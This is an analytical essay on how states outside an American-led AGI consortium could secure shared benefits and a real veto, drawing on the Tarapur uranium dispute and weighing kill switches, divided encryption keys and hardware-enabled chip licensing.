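The example leaves out generosity, which AGI could make much more affordable. If American voters valued the good done by sharing at 2 a year, the founder's benefit would rise from 4 to 6, and a patient founder would keep paying. But rich countries have not been reliably generous so far. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

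### A deal before anyone has won

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an earlier paper MacAskill co-wrote, argues that governments might accept stronger commitments while they are still unsure who will build AGI first. The United States and China could each promise to share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty if it won. Either country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

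The room this leaves for a deal depends on how quickly extra resources lose value. Suppose that a share *s* of the world's resources is worth √*s* to a government. A government with a chance *p* of winning everything should then accept any guaranteed share above *p*². If the United States has an 80% chance and China 20%, Washington should accept anything above 64% and Beijing anything above 4%, which leaves 32% to bargain over. If the chances are 95% and 5%, only about 9.5% is left, so a growing American lead would make a deal harder to reach.

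For a country with no chance of winning, such as Kenya, *p* is zero. Kenya would accept any share, but neither rival would gain any insurance by offering it one, since a promise to treat the United States well if Kenya wins would never take effect. The two rivals could use part of the 32% to pay generous benefits to everyone else, but this argument gives them no reason to.

A country with no powerful friend might still benefit from protections negotiated for others. Washington might want protection for Japan in case China won, and Beijing might want the same for Pakistan. The two could find it easier to promise respect for every country's sovereignty than to negotiate a list of protected countries. But they would have less reason to promise every country a share of the profits.

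The deal would still be hard to enforce, because the uncertainty that might lead rivals to sign it would not give the winner a reason to keep it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that the winner would have no incentive to share power once it had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It says credible commitments would be very challenging to make, but suggests that AI could help create them.

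OpenAI made a comparable promise while its success was still in doubt. It set a high cap on its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues noted reports that OpenAI planned to abandon this model to attract investors, and the company did so in October 2025. The non-profit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead, so it may not have lost out. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the new terms, but nobody represented the people in other countries who might have benefited from the old terms.

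### Fuel for the Tarapur reactors

India relied for years on an American promise to supply enriched uranium, which it could not easily make. The uranium fueled two reactors that General Electric built at Tarapur, north of Bombay. Under an agreement of 8 August 1963, the United States was to sell India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur needed for 30 years, and India was to use no other. A 1971 inspection agreement with the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, repeats the condition that India use American material and equipment at Tarapur only for peaceful purposes.

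In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from another reactor, which Canada had supplied and which ran with American heavy water. American fuel continued to reach Tarapur, with delays, but in March 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a grace period of up to two years, countries in India's position could receive American nuclear fuel only if they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, which India refused to do.

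President Jimmy Carter approved two more shipments in 1980, against the advice of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The House of Representatives voted to block them, but the Senate let them go ahead by 48 votes to 46. Deliveries stopped soon afterwards.

India argued that the United States had a binding duty to supply fuel until 1993, which it could not escape by changing its own law. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, and the test had used no material from Tarapur. American officials replied that exports had always been subject to American law, and that an explosion was not a peaceful use of American heavy water. The Carter administration also worried that if it refused to send fuel, India would consider itself free of its obligations, including inspections at Tarapur.

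A later Indian commentary, *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), describes a unilateral American cut-off that left the plant "high and dry", but dates it to the mid-1970s, several years too early.

In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel and that the inspections would continue. India had some leverage because the used fuel at Tarapur contained plutonium, which the United States did not want India to extract. When the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, France stopped supplying fuel too, and India turned to China and later to Russia.

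Tarapur is better evidence about whether a promise can survive a new law than about Fearon's argument. The United States changed its policy because of India's bomb, not because of a sudden large gain in its own strength, and India had also done something it knew Washington opposed. Powell counts one Congress's inability to bind another among the causes of commitment problems. Congress passed a law that overrode the Indian agreement even though the agreement, unlike Britain's wartime rights, was public and Congress had printed the proposed text in the record of a 1963 hearing.

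France could replace the United States because several countries could enrich uranium. Under MacAskill's plan, every possible replacement would either belong to the consortium or have given up frontier training to stay in good standing.

India tried to get better protection when it negotiated a new nuclear agreement in 2007. By then Congress had allowed the president to waive several of the legal restrictions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. In the agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2007), Washington reaffirmed its assurance of full access to fuel and agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve to cover interruptions over the reactors' lifetime. But the United States kept the legal right to end cooperation, and its assurance that it would use this right only in extraordinary circumstances was political and not legally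 binding.

### Making promises harder to break

A fuel reserve protects its owner because the supplier has already delivered the fuel. Non-members could similarly ask for payment in advance. Suppose the founder promises 5 a year for 20 years, but a country expects it to stop after four. Ignoring interest, the country should prefer any immediate payment above 20. A founder that meant to pay the full 100 would save money by paying 50 now, so if it could afford the 50 but refused, the country would have reason to doubt the promise.

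But the founder would probably get most of the money only after it had AGI. A government borrowing to pay for a trillion-dollar training run could not hand over a large share of future profits. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk help such as digital infrastructure, since about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. A country would keep its cables and power lines even if the founder later stopped sharing.

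Shares are another way to pay early, because they already have some value and might be worth far more after AGI. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposed public fund that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. If the fund held Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean shares as well as American ones, no single government could easily stop all its income. The fund would still do badly if the consortium kept most of the profits.

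Where countries hold such assets also matters. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves, most of it held in Europe. A founder could similarly put its own money at risk by leaving a deposit in a neutral country, to be paid to non-members if the founder stopped sharing benefits.

In the example above, cooperation is worth 4 after AGI and sharing costs 5. With a δ of 90%, a deposit of 14 would be enough to keep the founder paying. If cooperation were worth nothing, the deposit would have to be 50, the present value of everything the founder still owed, so the founder could just as well pay in advance.

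The neutral country would also have to resist pressure from a founder with AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if AI improved fast enough, the project could choose whether to give power back to anyone else. A trustee could do little about that. Computers placed abroad might give other countries some control that money in a bank would not.

American courts could enforce some promises, but Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later act that conflicts with it. Contracts are somewhat better protected. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not cancel the government's promise to repay certain bonds in gold, but the bondholder received no compensation because he had not shown a loss. International courts have even less power over the United States. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for supporting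 armed rebels and for other attacks, but Washington never paid.

Promises by companies may be easier to enforce, because governments can make companies obey their courts. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. They think companies would be more likely to comply if the promise were legally binding from the start. But Congress could change the law, and the foreigners who stood to lose could not vote against the change. Those foreigners might be safer if the same law also paid a dividend to American citizens, who could vote to protect it.

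The founder cannot take back knowledge that it has published. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast two inventions. The Chamberlen family, surgeons in London, kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies died in difficult births. In 1959 Volvo developed the modern three-point seat belt and let other manufacturers use it without paying royalties. An AGI consortium could similarly publish the designs of medicines, crops and batteries. A country that knew how to make a drug and had a factory would not need the founder's permission to keep making it.

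Published model weights would give a country much more independence, but Dennis and colleagues warn that nobody could realistically recall them if they proved dangerous. Access to cloud computing gives a country less security because the provider can withdraw it at any time. A founder worried about misuse will want that power to withdraw benefits, which is exactly what a country worried about the founder will want to avoid. Medicines and crop designs may suit both sides better than general-purpose models do.

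### Dependence on the benefits

A country can also end up worse off than before if it comes to rely on benefits that later stop. Suppose its clinics treat 100 patients a day. With the consortium's models they treat 140, so the country trains fewer doctors. If the founder then cuts off access, the clinics can treat only 80. Access added 40 patients a day, but losing it would remove 60, so the founder can threaten a loss larger than the original benefit.

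The country may still be right to accept. Compared with never having had the models, it treats 40 more patients a day while access lasts and 20 fewer after it ends. If it had to decide once, with these as the only two possible outcomes, it should refuse only if it thought the chance of a cut-off was above two-thirds. But accepting would make it much harder for the country to oppose the founder on other matters.

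Dennis and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A leading state could provide models freely until other governments relied on them, and then demand a change of policy. It could also restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restrictions as a benefit. Or it could require recipients to use only its companies' cloud services and forbid them to develop competing models.

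Other benefits can make a country more independent. Cash is the most flexible, because a government can spend it on schools or on another supplier. Computers, data and technical training can help local companies build systems in their own languages. But a country with new chips may lack the engineers to use them, and trained people can leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only about one-fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

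India limited its dependence on American uranium by building most of its other reactors to run on natural uranium, which does not need enrichment. Losing American fuel therefore threatened only one power station. A country could similarly use the consortium's models widely but keep enough trained staff and simpler systems to run its hospitals and power grid without them. This would reduce the founder's power to threaten it, but the country would have to pay for the extra capacity every year, even if the founder never cut it off.

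## Whether technical controls could give other states a real veto

Even a country with its own backup systems would be safer if the founder could not run the consortium's models without other countries' agreement, but a treaty alone cannot ensure that. If the United States held the weights and the computers and ignored a vote, no court or police force could make it hand them over. Britain's wartime right to consent to the use of the atomic bomb had the same weakness.

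Some researchers hope to close this enforcement gap with engineering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that controls built into chips might be most valuable where governments cannot trust legal remedies. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say that a trusted third party would ideally check compliance and even enforce the rules. But they think it would be extremely difficult to find one that every major power would accept, so they propose building those functions into the chips.

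Forethought's plan has three technical controls. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founder would have access to shutdown switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. The switches and encryption are meant to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI. However, the draft treaty text covers only the location of the computers, so governments that signed it as it stands would not get access to the switches or part of the encrypted weights.

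### Data centres in several countries

If the United States broke with its partners, it would still have the half of the computers on its own soil, and losing the other half might not hold it back for long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If the United States could keep adding computing power at that pace, it would make up the loss in about half a year.

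The partners could use their half of the computers only if they also had the weights. If the eight other founders split the foreign computers equally, each would host about 6% of the total, so the project would barely slow if the Netherlands shut its share down.

Still, this control has an advantage over the others, because Dutch police could close a data centre in the Netherlands. To keep it running, Washington would have to send people into an allied country against its government's wishes.

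### Shutdown switches

A kill switch can act on a single chip, a network connection or a whole data centre. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, points out that each switch has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of it and can carry out a shutdown order. The intervention owner need not be the company that built or owns the AI.

MacAskill's plan does not specify whether one founder could use the switch alone. If it could, New Zealand would have a veto over a project in which it might hold 0.2% of the votes. The project would also be fragile. If each of nine founders had a 1% chance per year of triggering the switch by mistake or through a hack, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be about 8.6% a year. Requiring four founders to act together would make such shutdowns very rare, as long as their errors were unrelated, but New Zealand could no longer stop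 the project by itself.

MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". He offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. A partner that did so would lose equipment it had paid for, and the United States would still have its own chips.

The switches that governments and companies were discussing in 2026 are for other purposes. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes an American bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or slowdown of models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Nvidia's Sentry, which can isolate a misbehaving AI agent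 within milliseconds. The US government would control the first switch, and the second is a security tool, so neither would help the Netherlands stop an American data centre.

### A key divided among nine founders

MacAskill's other safeguard is to encrypt the weights so that they can be read only if two-thirds of the founders agree. He suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret so that a set number of people can rebuild it but any smaller group learns nothing about it.

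Suppose the secret is the number 7. A straight line starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step, so its height is 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. Three people each receive one of these points. Any two of them can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One person cannot, because lines through a single point can start at any height. To require six people instead of two, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic that prevents five people from even narrowing down the answer.

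With nine founders and a threshold of six, any six can unlock the weights, and any four can prevent this by refusing, because only five others would remain. The United States would have 52% of the votes but only one of the nine parts of the key. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave it out, so six of its allies could unlock the model without it.

The United States would be unlikely to accept this, but the founders could divide the key differently. They could split it in two, give one piece to Washington, and divide the other among the eight partners so that any five could rebuild that piece. Washington would then have a veto, and any four partners acting together could still block use of the key.

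A veto that needs four partners may not hold under pressure. Suppose each partner that refuses has an 80% chance of resisting American threats and offers. If exactly four refuse, the chance that all of them hold out is about 41%. If five refuse, the chance that at least four hold out is 74%, and if all eight refuse, it is 99%. Partners would therefore have a fairly reliable veto only when most of them already agreed to refuse.

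Non-members hold no part of the key, and China and India would not get one by buying shares. An excluded state that feared some use of the model would have to persuade four founders to refuse on its behalf, although those founders share in the project's profits. Adding a tenth part for non-members and raising the threshold to seven would help a little, because non-members would then need only three founders to join them in blocking the key. They would also have to agree on who held their part and how to instruct that person.

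The lock also protects the weights only in storage. A processor normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and the weights are readable during training too. If six founders unlocked a model for medical research, the divided key would not stop the country hosting the computers from using the model for something else.

Computing directly on encrypted data would avoid this problem, but it has usually been too slow to be practical. The trade publication All About Industries reports that Intel's Heracles chip answered a test query in 14 microseconds, about a thousand times faster than the 15 milliseconds an ordinary server processor took. However, answering one query takes far less computation than running a frontier model. A less computationally demanding approach is to decrypt data only inside a protected part of the chip. Nvidia's H100 can do this, but Ansari found that current versions of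 the feature did not yet cover work spread over many chips, such as frontier training.

### Chips that need several governments' approval

The most ambitious proposal would put the veto inside the chips. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. Any attempt to open the case would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor could also block a large training run unless several states had approved it.

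James Petrie describes a simpler version in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). Thousands of small security circuits across the chip would each control something the chip needs to work, and would disable the chip when its licence ran out. According to Ansari, each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

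A licence might be easier to use as a veto than an off switch. The chips stop unless somebody signs, so a cautious government could delay its signature while it asked questions, without having to shut anything down. But the chips would keep working until the current licence expired, so a founder that had just received a three-month licence would have almost three months to do whatever its partners feared.

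Somebody must also decide who signs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all agree to any change in the rules on the chips. Smaller states could together count as one approver. This would be much better for excluded states than MacAskill's plan, because they could block a change even if every founder wanted it.

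But their veto would cover only changes to the rules. A majority of approvers could extend the existing rules, so that no single approver could use everyone's chips as leverage. Excluded states could keep a ban on a certain military use if it was in the original rules. But if those rules allowed the use, the United States could refuse to change them, and excluded states could not stop a majority from renewing them. Excluded states would therefore need to be in the talks that set the original rules.

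The paper also considers letting a large majority of states change the rules, but predicts that major states would insist on their own vetoes. If a country had no veto, the others could vote to slow down the type of chip it used or to make it share its technology.

### The power to stop and the power to steer

A veto over the chips can stop a model from running, but it cannot make the founder use the model in a particular way. If Kenya wants cheap access to a medical model, shutting down the data centre will not provide it. A shutdown also does not erase the drug designs or military plans the model has already produced.

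States could still use the power to stop as leverage to bargain for something else. *International Security Applications* predicts that a mutual veto would help lagging states make a leading state slow down or share its technology, although states would not use the veto regularly. For example, the Netherlands could refuse to sign the next licence until the consortium set a lower price for poor countries.

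A Dutch veto would work only if Washington believed the Netherlands might use it. Suppose a decision would do the Dutch 20 units of harm. Stopping every chip would do them 10 units of harm through lost services at home and 15 through American retaliation, so they would do better to give way. If they could stop only the training of new models, their hospitals would keep their software, and the harm would fall to 15. That is less than the harm from the decision, so they could credibly threaten to do it.

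A narrow veto is therefore more usable than a broad one. *International Security Applications* suggests putting research and everyday use on separate chips and applying the veto only to research. That veto would not help if the danger came from a model already in use. A wider shutdown might stop such a model, but Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions can cause more collateral damage.

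Small states would also have to decide quickly and with poor information. The founder might say that a delay would let China catch up, which a government without its own experts would find hard to check. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would use even domestic switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that Britain, one of MacAskill's proposed founders, has rejected calls for an AI kill switch. This is only weak evidence of how Britain would treat a switch over an American-led project, because such a switch would protect it from a foreign government.

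### A second project

These controls apply only to the consortium's own machines. The United States could avoid asking for permission by starting another project on ordinary chips. Members of MacAskill's consortium would promise not to do this, but the partners would need some way to check. Petrie and colleagues expect this to require a register of powerful chips, monitoring of the factories that make them, inspections, and ordinary spying.

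Large numbers of chips are hard to track. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. Those chips had as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The United States would not need to smuggle chips, because American companies already own large data centres at home.

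A country could also leave the system gradually by making new chips without the controls. Others would have time to react, because no country has a complete supply chain for frontier chips. But they would probably react by withholding machines or components, which few countries could do. The technical veto would then depend on bargaining power that those few countries already had.

The controls could even help the dominant founder if it secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could then veto any change in the rules, leaving its partners bound by limits that no longer constrained the founder. *International Security Applications* warns that this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states. It argues that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, since the partners could drop their own limits as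 soon as they detected cheating.

The paper uses a simple model of two rival blocs to examine whether such agreements would last. It assumes that each bloc values winning the AI race about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and that cheating first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. A 10% risk of catastrophe from an uncontrolled race could then be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement.

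The result is less reassuring when one side is dominant. In a simpler version, the present balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. A founder with a 75% chance of winning stays in the agreement if the risk of catastrophe is above about 11%, but a founder with a 95% chance stays only if the risk is above about 30%.

### What existed by 2026

The controls that would most restrain a founder are the least developed. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware, and the table combines some of those ratings with other evidence.

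| Control | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Governments could use them now |
| Dividing a key | An established method, though no AGI consortium exists to use it |
| Checking a chip's location with software | Demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 |
| Computing on encrypted data | Demonstrated on a single query |
| Off-switches built into chips | A detailed design that still needs research and development |
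| Disabling chips remotely | Needs research and development, and many states would object |
| Approval of training runs by several governments | An idea without a prototype |

Location checks measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a known place. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick response shows that the chip is nearby. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports the H100 demonstration. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses such checks as a way to enforce American export controls.

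The US Congress was considering a Chip Security Act that would require companies to check whether exported chips had been illegally diverted. As of November, negotiators were discussing it as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

The semiconductor industry's trade association had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could meet them.

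The bill would help the United States check on other countries, but would not help them check on the United States. It covers exported chips, so the Dutch government would not learn from it what was happening in a data centre in Texas. The bill would not create a veto either. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, supports the bill and quotes a clause saying that it may not be read as requiring a kill switch. Nvidia has publicly opposed putting kill switches in its chips.

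Stronger controls would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a way to meter a chip's use, and that metering would take another four years to become widespread. If they had started in April 2026, it would be widespread by some point between late 2031 and early 2034. MacAskill expects a trillion-dollar training run before then.

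Governments could start with less secure controls. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes software changes and additions to existing chips among its options. Petrie and colleagues suggest early systems might rely on locks, seals and cameras.

Such measures might not stop a state that controls the building. Ansari argues that no chip can be completely safe from a government that physically holds it, so the realistic goal is to make tampering leave evidence, as nuclear inspectors do. That evidence would show the partners that the founder had broken the rules, but they would still need some way to respond.

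### The founder's security objection

Washington could reasonably object that sharing control would make the project easier to steal from and sabotage. Forethought concedes that involving more actors could make information security harder. If each site running the model had a 2% chance per year of losing the weights to a spy, nine sites would have a nearly 17% chance of at least one theft per year. A hostile government might also break into the least secure founder's systems and use that founder's switch to shut the project down.

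Dividing the key answers part of this objection, because a thief would need six of the nine parts. If each part had a 10% chance of being stolen, and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing at least six would be about 1 in 16,000. A single key kept in Washington would be much more exposed. Likewise, a switch that needed four founders would be much harder to sabotage than one that any founder could use.

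The objection also depends on the alternative. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that preventing well-resourced states from stealing model weights might be impossible without government help. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, a level that would probably stop criminal gangs but not leading states. A consortium with government protection might therefore be safer than a private company. It would be harder to show that a consortium was safer than a purely American government project, which could have the same protection and fewer people with access.

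The founders could reduce the risk of theft by running the model at only two or three sites. But if those sites were all in the United States, the partners would lose the one control their own police could enforce.
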